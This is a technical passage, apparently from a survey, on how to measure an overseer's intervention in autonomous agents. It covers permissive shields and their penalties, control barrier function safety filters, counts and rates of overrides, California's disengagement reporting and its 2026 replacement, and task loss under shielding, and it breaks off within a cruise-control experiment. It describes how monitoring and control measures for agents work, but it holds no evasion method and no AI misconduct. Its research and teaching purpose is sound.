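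Averaging over an infinite run also hides some real differences. In the original game, where the agent needs to reach B only once, every multi-strategy that forces the move at some point and then leaves the agent alone has an average penalty of zero. Forcing the agent out immediately therefore scores the same as letting it stay for a million steps before forcing it out. The average suits an overseer that intervenes regularly, but not one that oversees a task that ends.

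Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, study games that also involve chance, and they add penalties up instead of averaging them. Let ψ(*s*, *a*) be the penalty for removing action *a* in state *s*. The local penalty in a state is the sum of ψ over the actions removed there. They combine local penalties in two ways:

- The static penalty is the sum of the local penalties over all the states in the model.
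- The dynamic penalty is the expected sum of the local penalties over a run, counting a state's penalty each time the agent has to choose an action there. The agent's permitted choices and the environment's behaviour are the ones that make this sum largest.

These measures can rank two overseers in opposite orders. Suppose every removed action has a penalty of 1. Overseer A removes five actions in a state that the agent visits, on average, at most once in a thousand runs. Overseer B removes one action in a state that the agent may visit 200 times in a run.

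| | Static penalty | Dynamic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 5 | 0.005 |
| Overseer B | 1 | 200 |

The dynamic penalty seems closer to what a user would notice, but it requires a model of how likely each state is, while the static penalty needs only a list of states and actions. Dräger and colleagues warn that either penalty is mainly useful for comparing multi-strategies and may have no meaning by itself.

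### The robot example

Dräger and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot that moves between four locations, which we can picture as the corners of a square. It starts in the northwest and has to reach the southeast in at most five moves on average. A second robot may get in its way when it moves east. The move can then fail, and the first robot has to try again.

The two sensible routes are south and then east, which takes 3.5 moves on average, and east and then south, which takes 5. Both are within the limit of 5 moves, so the overseer can leave the robot free to choose between them at the start. The only action it must remove is going north from the southwest corner. With a penalty of 1 for each removed action, the static penalty is 1, and no overseer that removes actions outright can do better. If the limit is 16 moves, even this action can stay and the penalty is 0.

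The dynamic penalty for the same overseer depends on how long the robot spends in the southwest corner. The overseer removes "north" each time the robot chooses a move there, including when it retries a failed move east. A robot that takes the other route never incurs this penalty, but the measure uses the permitted route with the highest penalty.

### Why chance can leave more freedom

An overseer can also decide at random which actions to offer. Dräger and colleagues prove that this can lower the penalty, and a slight variation on their proof shows why. An agent chooses once between action *a*, with a reward of 1, and action *b*, with a reward of 0. Its expected reward must be at least 0.5, and the penalty for removing *b* is 1.

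If the overseer always offers *b*, the agent may always take it and earn nothing. An overseer that doesn't randomise therefore has to remove *b*, for a penalty of 1. If it tosses a coin and removes *b* only on heads, the agent earns at least 0.5 on average whatever it does, and the expected penalty is 0.5. For the robot example, Dräger and colleagues give a randomised overseer with a penalty of 0.7 instead of 1.

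Randomizing which options the agent is offered helps because these rules concern averages, so a harmful option can be acceptable some of the time. It would not help with a rule that the agent must never enter an unsafe state, because offering the dangerous action even once in a million steps could break it.

If the overseer can randomise, there may be no optimal intervention. Suppose an agent has to leave room A eventually, and the overseer removes "stay" with a small probability ε at each step. The agent will then leave with probability 1, and the static penalty is ε. A smaller ε always lowers this penalty, but at ε = 0 the agent could stay for ever. The dynamic penalty, however, doesn't shrink with ε. An agent that stays whenever it can will be in A for 1/ε steps on average, with an expected penalty of ε at each, so the expected total is 1 whatever the value of ε. By this measure, forcing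 the agent out at once is no worse than letting it stay for a thousand steps on average.

Dräger and colleagues prove that finding the best multi-strategy is NP-hard for static and dynamic penalties, with or without randomisation, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, in which a hiker has to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Here each possible removal contributes some reward and has a penalty, and the overseer has to reach the required reward with the lowest total penalty. Whether one removal is worthwhile therefore depends on all the others. Safety games are easier because the overseer can judge each action separately by whether it stays in the winning region. Wen and colleagues note that, for a simple kind of safety rule, the time needed to find the most permissive strategy grows in proportion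 to the size of the game and of the rule.

Dräger and colleagues use a standard optimisation method that finds increasingly permissive multi-strategies. A designer short of time can stop it early and still have an overseer that enforces the rule.

### From permissive strategies to minimal shields

For safety rules, permissiveness and transparency lead to the same overseer. If the overseer has full information, the most permissive winning strategy gives the minimally correct shield.

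Cano Córdoba proves this by contradiction. Suppose the shield built from that strategy blocks action *a* in state *s*, but another sound shield allows it. Because the most permissive strategy excludes *a*, taking *a* could lead to a state from which no strategy can guarantee safety. If an agent proposes *a* in *s*, the second shield allows it, and the environment may then force a violation whatever the shield does next. The second shield is therefore not sound, so every sound shield must block *a* in *s*.

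The theorem applies to preemptive shields and to post-posed shields that take their replacement actions from a winning strategy. Cano Córdoba extends it to delayed observations, provided that the comparison covers only shields and agents with the same delay and memory limits. So missing information does not always rule out uniqueness, although it did for the supervisor that could not see the start buttons.

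The most permissive strategy doesn't determine which replacement a post-posed shield should use. Suppose a delivery robot proposes an unsafe turn, and the safe actions are slowing down and returning to its depot. A shield that always slows the robot and one that always sends it back are equally permissive, but sending it back could ruin the delivery. Corsi and colleagues choose the safe action closest to the proposed one. They point out that this doesn't guarantee anything about long-term performance, and that choosing the best replacement is still an open problem.

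### Do unused options matter?

One objection is that permissiveness counts options that no competent agent would use. The robot trying to reach the southeast corner quickly has no reason to go north from the southwest, so it loses nothing when the overseer removes that action, but the penalty is still 1.

In the same example, suppose that another overseer removes "south" at the start and nothing else that matters. The robot has to go east and then south, which takes five moves on average and so satisfies the limit. It never reaches the southwest corner, so the overseer can leave every action there available. This overseer also has a static penalty of 1 and is therefore equally permissive, even though it has removed the robot's fastest route and added 1.5 moves to its best possible average in order to preserve an action the robot can no longer use. A designer could fix this by giving "south"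 a higher penalty, but would have to know in advance which route the robot needs.

Numerical penalties also depend on how finely the designer divides up the actions. Suppose one overseer forbids the top fifth of a valve's range, and another forbids two of a heater's settings. If the valve has five settings, the first overseer removes one action and the second removes two. If the designer divides the valve's range into 100 settings instead, the first removes 20 and looks ten times as restrictive as the second, although both overseers forbid the same things as before. Dividing each penalty by that device's number of settings would avoid this, but the designer would then have to decide how much the whole valve matters compared with the whole heater.

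Inclusion avoids this problem, because if one overseer permits everything another does, that remains true after we split the actions more finely. But inclusion has a related problem with states. Corsi and colleagues divide a robot's continuous surroundings into a grid of cells and treat each cell as a single state. Their shield must block an action throughout a cell if it might be unsafe from one part of the cell, even if it would be safe from most of it. The shield is therefore the most permissive one for the grid, but not necessarily for the real robot. A finer grid may allow more actions, but the shield then takes longer to compute.

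Defenders of permissiveness reply that a designer often doesn't know which options will matter, because the agent may still be learning, someone may replace it, or its goals may change. Dräger and colleagues want controllers that keep working if an action becomes unavailable or someone adds a new constraint while the system is running. Bouyer and colleagues also point out that multi-strategies for separate rules can be combined.

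Corsi and colleagues put this into practice with robots that discover obstacles as they move. They compute the most permissive controller for each possible obstacle in advance. When several obstacles appear, they keep only the actions that all the relevant controllers permit, and then remove any that lead to dead ends. Because none of the original controllers removed a safe action unnecessarily, the combination still contains every controller that is safe for all the obstacles. If each controller had kept only one safe action, two of them might have had no action in common even where a safe one existed. In their tests, combining controllers was up to five times faster than computing one from scratch.

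The same approach works before anyone knows the reward. Wen and colleagues first compute a permissive strategy, then let the agent learn which permitted actions earn the most reward. If the permissive strategy includes every winning strategy, the agent can still find the best behaviour that obeys the rule, whatever the reward is.

Wen and colleagues also tested what happens when the strategy leaves out some options. On a three-by-three grid, a robot had to avoid another robot and keep returning to either of two given cells. It earned rewards for positions diagonal to the other robot, and its total discounted reward could not exceed 10. Because the return requirement is a liveness rule, they replaced it with a series of increasingly loose deadlines, each of which has a most permissive strategy. The robot's reward rose from 8.09 with the tightest deadline to 9.46 and then 9.86 as they relaxed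 the deadline. Its learning time rose from about 10 seconds to 276.

This supports the defenders when one overseer permits everything that another does, because the best behaviour under the more permissive overseer is at least as good as the best under the other. That holds for any reward and any agent able to find the best behaviour. An override rate or a task loss, by contrast, depends on the agent being measured.

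However, a real agent may not find the best behaviour, and extra options can slow its learning or give it more ways to choose badly. The argument also doesn't apply to penalty totals, as the two robot overseers with equal penalties show. If each of two overseers removes options that the other allows, a designer has to decide how much each lost option matters, which requires some idea of what the agent will be asked to do.

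## Counting overrides and measuring their size

Transparency and permissiveness both depend on a formal rule, and computing a permissive overseer usually also requires a model of the environment. Many people who run agents have neither a rule nor a model, but they have logs of the actions the agent proposed and the actions that took place, so they count the differences or measure their size.

Both measures have the same form. If *a*ₜ is the proposed action at step *t*, *e*ₜ is the executed action and *d* is a distance between actions, the total deviation over a run is

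*D* = Σ *d*(*a*ₜ, *e*ₜ).

Suppose a car proposes speeds of 50, 60 and 70 km/h at three successive steps, and the overseer holds it to 50, 55 and 60. If *d* is the absolute difference between the two speeds at each step, *D* is 0 + 5 + 10 = 15. To count overrides, we let *d* be 0 if the two actions are the same and 1 if they differ, which makes *D* 2. A count is a deviation that treats every change as equally large, and it works even for actions with no natural distance between them.

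Neither measure needs a reward function, which helps with a task like tidying a kitchen, where it is hard to write down what each step is worth. An engineer needs only a log of the proposed and executed actions, which the robot-training system in *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) records at every step.

Overrides also happen often enough to measure. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that severe outcomes are so rare that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show that one self-driving system is safer than another. But a test car that needs a human takeover every 10,000 miles produces a hundred takeovers in a million miles. If the car's routes and its overseer stay the same, a falling takeover rate is good evidence that the car is improving.

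### The nearest safe action

Control engineers also use deviation to design overseers. A control barrier function *h* gives each state a safety margin, which is zero or more if the state is safe and negative otherwise. For a robot near a wall, *h* could be the distance to the wall. A filter based on this function permits an action only if the next state satisfies

*h*(*x*ₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ)*h*(*x*ₖ),

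where γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. The margin can then shrink by at most a fraction γ at each step. If γ is 0.2 and the robot is 10 metres from the wall, it must still be at least 8 metres away after one step and 6.4 after two, so it has to slow down as it approaches. When the proposed action meets the condition, the filter passes it on. Otherwise the filter executes the closest action that does, which *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes as a "minimally invasive projection problem".

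For many machines, the condition is linear in the action. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) writes it as *a*·*u* ≥ *b*, where *u* is a list of numbers such as motor commands, and *a* and *b* depend on the current state. Given a proposal *p*, the filter has to

minimise ½‖*u* − *p*‖² subject to *a*·*u* ≥ *b*.

If *p* already satisfies the constraint, the answer is *p*. If it doesn't, the answer lies on the boundary, where *a*·*u* = *b*. Only movement in the direction of *a* brings the action closer to the boundary, and any sideways movement adds distance without helping. So *u* = *p* + λ*a* for some number λ. Substituting this into *a*·*u* = *b* gives

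λ = (*b* − *a*·*p*) / ‖*a*‖²,

and the deviation is λ‖*a*‖ = (*b* − *a*·*p*) / ‖*a*‖.

Suppose the first component must be at least 2 and the agent proposes (0.5, 1). Then *a* = (1, 0), *b* = 2 and *a*·*p* = 0.5, so λ = 1.5. The filter executes (2, 1), a deviation of 1.5. It leaves the second component unchanged because the constraint doesn't involve it.

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) explains that there is only one nearest action under these conditions. It also analyses how such filters can go wrong, for instance by stopping a machine where it was never supposed to stop. Suppose a robot is heading straight for a round pillar with its goal directly behind it. The smallest safe correction removes the forward motion and adds nothing sideways, so the robot stops in front of the pillar. The robot keeps proposing to move forward, and the filter keeps overriding it. Each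 correction is the smallest available, but the total deviation grows for as long as the robot stays switched on.

### Choosing a distance

Which allowed action is nearest depends on how much each component matters. Suppose the two components must add up to at least 3, and the agent again proposes (0.5, 1), which is 1.5 short. With ordinary distance, the filter raises both by 0.75 and executes (1.25, 1.75). *Finite-Step Algorithms* allows a weight on each component's squared change. If the second component has four times the weight of the first, the filter raises the first by 1.2 and the second by only 0.3.

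A change of units has the same effect as a change of weights. If an engineer switches a car's steering angle from radians to degrees and changes nothing else, the squared changes in the angle become about 3,300 times as large. The filter will then brake in situations where it used to steer.

The way we combine the components also matters. Suppose one overseer changes an action by (1.5, 0) and another changes it by (1, 1).

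| Measure | Change of (1.5, 0) | Change of (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 1 | 1 |
| Components changed | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of the changes | 1.5 | 2 |
| Straight-line distance | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| Largest single change | 1.5 | 1 |

Both overseers have the same number of overrides, but the first intervenes less by two of these measures and the second by two others. An engineer who worries about sudden jolts could use the largest single change, while one who pays for every unit of fuel could use the sum.

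Real motors have limits, which complicate both the correction and its measurement. If the first component in the example above cannot exceed 1, reducing (1.25, 1.75) to (1, 1.75) breaks the constraint, because the total is 2.75. The nearest action that respects both conditions is (1, 2). *Finite-Step Algorithms* also allows for agents that propose more than the motors can deliver. The filter must correct these proposals even when they are harmless, so the total deviation includes changes unrelated to safety.

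### Why correcting early can cost less

Making the smallest correction at every step doesn't guarantee the smallest total correction. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small drone that flies past two spherical obstacles to a goal about 14 metres away. The agent is a simple controller that steers for the goal and ignores the obstacles. It proposes an acceleration every 0.15 seconds for 90 steps. The cost of each override is the squared distance between the proposed and executed accelerations, and the cost of a run is the sum over its steps.

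Autenrieb and colleagues compared four filters that all enforce the same barrier conditions. The conventional filter makes the smallest correction at each step. Another, from earlier work by Alipour Shahraki and Lessard, starts from a command based on estimated long-run task cost and executes the safe action nearest to it. A planning filter finds the lowest-cost corrections over the next 15 steps, executes the first and plans again. Their own filter uses a neural network that estimates how much correction the agent will still need from each state.

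| Filter | Mean cost, 100 starts | Cost of one run from rest | Largest one-step cost in that run | Smallest clearance in that run | Mean computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest correction at each step | 200.5 | 218.0 | 14.0 | 6 cm | 0.31 ms |
| Nearest to a task-based command | 188.8 | 209.8 | 13.2 | 6 cm | 0.50 ms |
| Learned estimate of later corrections | 101.3 | 93.6 | 10.6 | 22 cm | 3.31 ms |
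| Planning 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 85.5 | 6.2 | 22 cm | 24.97 ms |

For the run from rest, the lowest cost of any solution found offline was 74.4. The learned filter had a lower cost than the conventional one from all 100 starts. Two more networks, trained from different random initializations, cut the mean cost by 50.6% and 49.2%, close to the first network's 49.5%.

The first step of the run from rest shows where the reduction in cost comes from. The agent proposes to accelerate towards the goal, which the barrier conditions allow, so the conventional filter does nothing. The network's estimate of the cost of later corrections then rises by 2.04. The learned filter instead makes a correction with a cost of 0.72, and the estimate falls by 0.70. Correcting at the first step therefore lowers the estimated cost of later corrections by about 2.74 compared with doing nothing.

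Early corrections can be smaller partly because they have longer to take effect. To pass an obstacle 2 metres further to the side, a drone that is 10 seconds away needs an extra sideways speed of 0.2 m/s, while one that is a second away needs 2 m/s. Squaring these widens the gap, to 0.04 against 4. Squaring also gives a lower total when a correction is spread out. One change of 2 gives 4, but ten changes of 0.2, which add up to the same amount, give only 0.4. A count of overrides would instead favour the single large change. Correcting early reduces the squared total less in the simulation than in this example, partly because the agent keeps steering for the goal and the filter has to keep correcting it.

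To choose an action, the learned filter combines the cost ℓ of the current override with the network's estimate *W* of the cost still to come. It calculates

*r* = ℓ + *W*(next state) − *W*(current state).

If the estimate were perfect, *r* would be zero for the best action and would measure how much any other action wasted. The filter chooses the action that minimises ½ℓ plus 10 times the square of *r*, counting negative *r* as zero, among the actions that meet the barrier conditions. Because the filter always enforces these conditions, a badly trained network can make it wasteful but not unsafe, as long as the model of the drone is right.

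The same quantity gives a check on each completed run. When we add up *r* over all the steps, the estimates for the intermediate states cancel out, so the total cost is at most *W*(start) − *W*(end) plus the sum of the positive values of *r*. For the run from rest, this bound is about 89.7 + 11.0 = 100.7. The actual cost was 93.6, and the conventional filter's cost was 218.0, far above the bound. For each of the three networks, the check confirmed an improvement from at least 99 of the 100 starts.

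The saving may not carry over to other settings. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing. The network also estimates corrections to one particular agent, so a new agent would need a new network. The early correction changes an action that the rule permits, which a transparent overseer could not do.

All four filters brought the drone safely to its goal from all 100 starts, but the conventional filter's squared deviation was more than twice the planning filter's. Deviation also depends on the quality of the agent's proposals. This agent would fly into obstacles without a filter, so a large part of the deviation in the table comes from keeping it out of them.

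### What counts as one override

A person who takes control of a robot for 20 steps has overridden it once or 20 times, depending on how we count. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures takeovers and steps separately. Intervention frequency is the number of takeovers divided by the number of actions, and intervention intensity is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps. In a task of 100 steps, a single takeover of 20 steps gives a frequency of 0.01 and an intensity of 0.25. Ten takeovers of one step each give a frequency of 0.10 and an intensity of 0.11.

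Counting interventions and counting the actions people take during them give opposite rankings in *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), which presents a robot that asks for human help when its situation is unfamiliar or looks risky. On a simulated peg-insertion task, the full system had 27 interventions after training, and a version without the risk test had 30. But people performed 426 actions for the full system and only 237 for the other version, because the full system's average intervention was twice as long.

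Ai and colleagues report three measures of human intervention. Their robots did household jobs such as preparing breakfast bowls and boxing up books, while a person watched and took control by touching a grip. After every 25 attempts, the researchers retrained the robot on the corrections. Between the first round and the fourth, the number of takeovers per attempt fell by 63.4%, the share of time under human control by 69.5%, and the total length of takeovers per attempt by 72.0%. The total length fell more than the number, so the average takeover became about a quarter shorter. The robots' average success rate without help rose from 25.6% before the corrections to 93.9% after them, so overrides fell mostly because the robots improved.

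The rate also depends on who is overseeing. When three people each trained a robot to hang up a mug, one was in control for 34.6% of the first round and the other two for about 16%. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three measures includes the time people spend watching. An override count similarly leaves out every permission prompt that a user reads and approves.

A count of overrides also doesn't show whether they were improvements. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots and tended to step in when progress stalled. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, judged by the reward that could follow from each action.

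The override rate also depends on how cautious the designer makes an automated overseer. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) therefore recommends publishing intervention measures with a description of the detector and its calibration data.

The intervention rate can also depend on the averaging method. *Safe Embodied AI* calculates the share of overridden steps in each episode (one attempt at the task), then averages those shares over episodes. *UniIntervene* (2026), a study of robot arms that learn with human help, divides all intervention steps by all robot steps. If a robot has five overridden steps in an episode of 10 steps and none in an episode of 90, the first method gives 25% and the second gives 5%.

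### Per action, trip, hour or mile

A rate also needs a denominator. Suppose one self-driving car works in a city and another on highways, and both drive 1,000 miles.

| | City car | Highway car |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 100 | 20 |
| Trips | 200 | 20 |
| Overrides | 20 | 10 |
| Overrides per 1,000 miles | 20 | 10 |
| Overrides per 100 hours | 20 | 50 |
| Overrides per 100 trips | 10 | 50 |

The highway car has fewer takeovers per mile, and the city car has fewer per hour and per trip. If both cars choose an action ten times a second, the ranking per action is the same as the ranking per hour. But a car that chose twice as often would halve its takeovers per action without driving differently.

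The right denominator depends on the question. A company that hires safety drivers cares about overrides per hour, and a passenger cares about overrides per trip. Lin and colleagues emphasise that any count reflects both how a system behaves and how many opportunities it has to go wrong. There are more such opportunities in a mile of crowded city streets than in a mile of empty highway, and dividing by miles doesn't correct for that.

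### Disengagement reports in California

From 2014, California required companies that tested self-driving cars on its roads to report every "disengagement" to its Department of Motor Vehicles. The rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Once a year, companies had to describe the cause of each disengagement in plain language and state who or what had initiated it and what kind of road it happened on. They also had to report how many miles each car had driven autonomously each month.

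The rule required reports to include the type of road where each disengagement happened, but not the number of miles driven on each type, so nobody could work out separate disengagement rates for freeways and city streets. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists this as one reason for caution about the data.

The reports nevertheless made it easy to rank companies. For 2019, according to Claims Journal (2020), Waymo drove 13,219 miles per disengagement, Cruise 12,221, Zoox about 1,700 and Apple about 118. Tesla reported no disengagements, but only one autonomous journey, of 12 miles. A DMV spokesman said the reports were not meant for comparing companies, because the companies tested in different ways and places. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo and Zoox also tested in suburbs or on freeways, where takeovers are usually less frequent.

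Chance alone could explain the 8% gap between Waymo and Cruise. All 62 companies together drove nearly 2.9 million miles, so these two had at most about 240 disengagements between them. With so few, the ratio of their rates has a standard error of at least 13%, if disengagements are independent.

Companies also counted different things. In Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, explained that drivers sometimes took over out of courtesy to other road users or as a precaution. *Safety Case Templates* notes that some manufacturers left out takeovers they considered unnecessary. To decide whether a takeover was necessary, a company has to judge what would have happened without it, and can use simulations to do so.

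Apple's disengagement rate shows how much the definition can matter. The company changed its counting method in mid-2018, according to a letter to the DMV described in AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV*. Up to June, it counted 40,198 takeovers by drivers and 36,359 disengagements by the software in 24,604 miles, or about three per mile. After that, it counted only "Important Disengagements" and had 28 in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. The rate fell by a factor of about 6,200, and it is impossible to tell from the totals how much of the drop was due to better driving. In 2019, Apple averaged 118 miles per disengagement, far more than the single mile that Claims Journal gives for 2018, but about one-seventeenth of Apple's own figure for late 2018.

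The case for the reports is stronger when a company counts the same way each year. Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate had halved in a year, from 0.18 to 0.09 per 1,000 miles, and presented this as a sign that its cars were improving. The figures imply about 63 disengagements in 2017 and 110 in 2018, when Waymo drove more than three times as far. With that many disengagements, chance can't explain the drop, but a change in routes could. A year later, Waymo said that the metric "does not provide relevant insights into the capabilities of the Waymo Driver". Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, told Claims Journal that some of the companies' objections were valid but others came across as "disingenuous", because companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement.

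Publishing the figure also gave companies reasons to change their behaviour. Vogt said it led them to test and give demonstrations in easier places. Waymo, by contrast, said it sought out difficult places, where each disengagement exposed a problem it could fix, so a company that learned faster could report a worse rate. Companies could also test in Arizona or Florida, which did not require disclosure. Chris Urmson, then chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora, worried that test drivers might feel pressure not to take over. This is the most dangerous of these incentives, because a driver who hesitates in order to protect the company's figure may cause a crash that taking over would have prevented.

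### The 2026 rules

The DMV published what appears to be the last full year of disengagement data in February 2026. Its announcement, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), repeated that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. The reports also left out simulated tests, tests in other states, and all driving under deployment permits, which allow companies to offer a commercial service.

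On 28 April 2026, the DMV adopted regulations that abolished disengagement reports (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The industry had pressed for this, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), a car makers' association, had questioned whether disengagements were a valid way to assess safety. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV agreed that many disengagements happened for routine reasons and concluded that reporting them "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary ones, although the text of the rule mentioned only technical failures and takeovers needed for safety. Given this discrepancy, it is not surprising that companies also differed on what to count.

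Companies now have to report three more specific kinds of event, along with the miles they drive. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines each kind.

| Event | What counts | Details required |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Time, place and cause |
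| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it | Minutes stopped, and whether it blocked emergency vehicles |
| Hard braking | A car slows by at least 3 m/s, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Drop in speed and the type of object that triggered it |

The DMV gave companies 120 days from the date the rules took effect to start filing these reports. For immobilisations and hard braking, the reports include both the number of events and the size of each. Hard braking also has a threshold that instruments can check, so companies have less room to choose what to count.

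The new rules also require reports of system failures, immobilisations and mileage for deployed cars as well as test cars. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. No rule required a report when a power cut in San Francisco stopped Waymo cars in the road in December 2025. The Assembly's paper says that the DMV learned of such incidents only from social media and the news.

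Reports of system failures still depend on a company's judgement. Suppose a test car misjudges a gap in traffic while all its equipment is working normally, and the driver takes over just in time to prevent a crash. Under the old rule, this was a disengagement because safety required the driver to act. Under the new rule, the company has to report it only if the misjudgement counts as a malfunction or degraded performance. If the company decides that it doesn't, the override will not appear in the figures.

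## Task performance lost to overrides

Someone who buys a delivery robot wants parcels delivered. If an overseer overrides the robot a hundred times a day and every parcel still arrives on time, the buyer has lost nothing. If it intervenes once and the robot never leaves the depot, the buyer has lost a day's work. Many machine learning researchers therefore measure neither the number of overrides nor their size, and instead compare how well the agent does its task with and without the overseer:

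task loss = expected return without the overseer − expected return with it.

The return is the sum Σ γᵗrₜ that the agent tries to maximise. It reflects losses that the other measures miss. If a blocked agent wastes ten steps looking for another route, those steps lower its return. A preemptive shield can also lower the return, even though no overrides appear in the logs.

Counts and distances are cheaper to collect than task loss, so it would be useful to know when they can stand in for it.

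### Splitting the loss among overrides

Kakade and Langford (2002) proved the performance difference lemma, which compares any two policies in the same environment, in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Here, the two policies are the agent's own and the combined policy of the agent and overseer.

Let *V*(*s*) be the expected return from state *s* if the agent continues without an overseer. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected return if action *a* is taken in *s* and the agent then continues as before, so *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected value of *r* + γ*V*(*s*′), where *s*′ is the next state.

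Now take a run with the overseer, in which the executed actions are *e*₀, *e*₁ and so on. We can write its return as

Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ = *V*(*s*₀) + Σ γᵗ[*r*ₜ + γ*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)],

because the added terms cancel one another except for a single −*V*(*s*₀). The expected value of the bracket is *Q*(*s*ₜ, *e*ₜ) − *V*(*s*ₜ), and *V*(*s*ₜ) is the average of *Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) over the actions *a*ₜ that the agent might propose. The expected return without the overseer is *V*(*s*₀), so subtracting gives

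task loss = E Σ γᵗ[*Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *Q*(*s*ₜ, *e*ₜ)].

If the overseer lets an action through unchanged, the two *Q* values are equal and the term is zero. The loss is therefore the sum, over the overridden moments, of how much worse the substituted action is for the task. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) interprets the lemma as a form of credit assignment, working out how much each action contributed to a result.

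Suppose a robot can reach a storeroom in 10 minutes by the left door or 12 by the right. It proposes the left door, but the overseer sends it to the right one, which adds 2 minutes. After 8 minutes it arrives at the right door, with 4 minutes to go. The overseer blocks it again and sends it round by the loading bay, which takes 22 minutes, 18 more than the 4 it had left. The journey takes 30 minutes instead of 10, so the total loss is 20 minutes. The first override seems to lose only 2 minutes because *Q* is calculated as if the robot will be left alone afterwards. An overseer that always picked the replacement with the highest *Q* would ignore its own later overrides in the same way.

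The formula can also be used to measure the loss in a simulator. At each override, an engineer can save the state and run the simulator from it twice without the overseer, once starting with the proposed action and once with the executed one. The differences in return, weighted by γᵗ and summed over a run, equal the task loss on average.

### When a count or a distance is enough

If every override makes the outcome worse by the same amount *c*, the task loss is *c* times the expected number of overrides, with later ones counting for less if γ is below 1. Counting overrides also ranks two overseers correctly if the average loss per override is the same for both. This is plausible when each block leads to one quick retry.

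Total deviation is a good proxy for lost performance if the loss from each override is proportional to the distance between the two actions. For example, a heater might deliver the same warmth for each unit of fuel, so withholding two units loses twice as much warmth as withholding one. But if the agent has already found the best setting, and performance changes smoothly around it, a small change barely reduces performance and the loss grows with the square of the distance, so squared deviation is the better proxy.

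Distance can also give an upper bound on the loss without being proportional to it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) uses the lemma to derive one. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss in average reward per step is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average distance between the two policies, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. If γ is 0.99 and an overseer moves 1% of the probability from one action to another at every step, the distance is 0.02 and the bound is 2, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

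Even rare overrides can greatly reduce an agent's return. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99, but at each step there is a 1% chance that the overseer overrides it and leaves it stuck, earning nothing from then on. Its expected return falls from 100 to about 50, although no run contains more than one override.

Override counts can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose a car plans to drive 100 km on a motorway at 100 km/h and chooses its speed and steering ten times a second. One overseer holds it to 95 km/h all the way. Another delays a lane change by two seconds because of a motorbike alongside, and the car misses its exit and has to drive 20 km to the next one and back. The second overseer overrides far fewer decisions but delays the car more.

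| | Speed limit | Delayed lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden actions | about 37,900 | 20 |
| Time lost | 3 minutes | 24 minutes |

Overrides can also improve performance, in which case their terms in the sum are negative. This cannot happen if the agent's policy is already the best one for the reward, because then no action has a higher *Q* than the one it proposes, but most agents' policies are not that good. An overseer can save time by turning round a car that is heading for a closed road, and a check on a language model agent can also raise its success rate. The drone that Autenrieb and colleagues simulated could not have flown past the obstacles without its filter.

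### The cruise-control experiment

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt and colleagues tested whether fewer overrides mean better performance. They simulated a car that has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. At regular intervals, each car can accelerate, keep its speed or slow down. A run scores better the closer the car stays to the one in front.

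Researchers trained an agent to control a car, using 12,000 episodes without a shield and a penalty for crashing. They then added the most permissive shield they could compute from simulations of the car.

When the shield rejects an action, more than one safe action may remain. The baseline shield chose among them at random. Two other versions used another 4,000 episodes to learn which replacements to choose, one to minimize overrides and the other to minimize cost. A third took the safe action the agent rated highest. For comparison, Brorholt and colleagues also trained an agent with the shield in place from the start.

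| Version | Cost | Overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Replacement that minimises overrides | 11,791 (+3.7%) | 11.43 (−15.3%) |
| Replacement that minimises cost | 10,768 (−5.3%) | 17.43 (+29.1%) |
| Replacement the agent rates highest | 11,493 (+1.1%) | 14.55 (+7.8%) |
| Agent trained under the shield | 6,912 (−39.2%) | not applicable |

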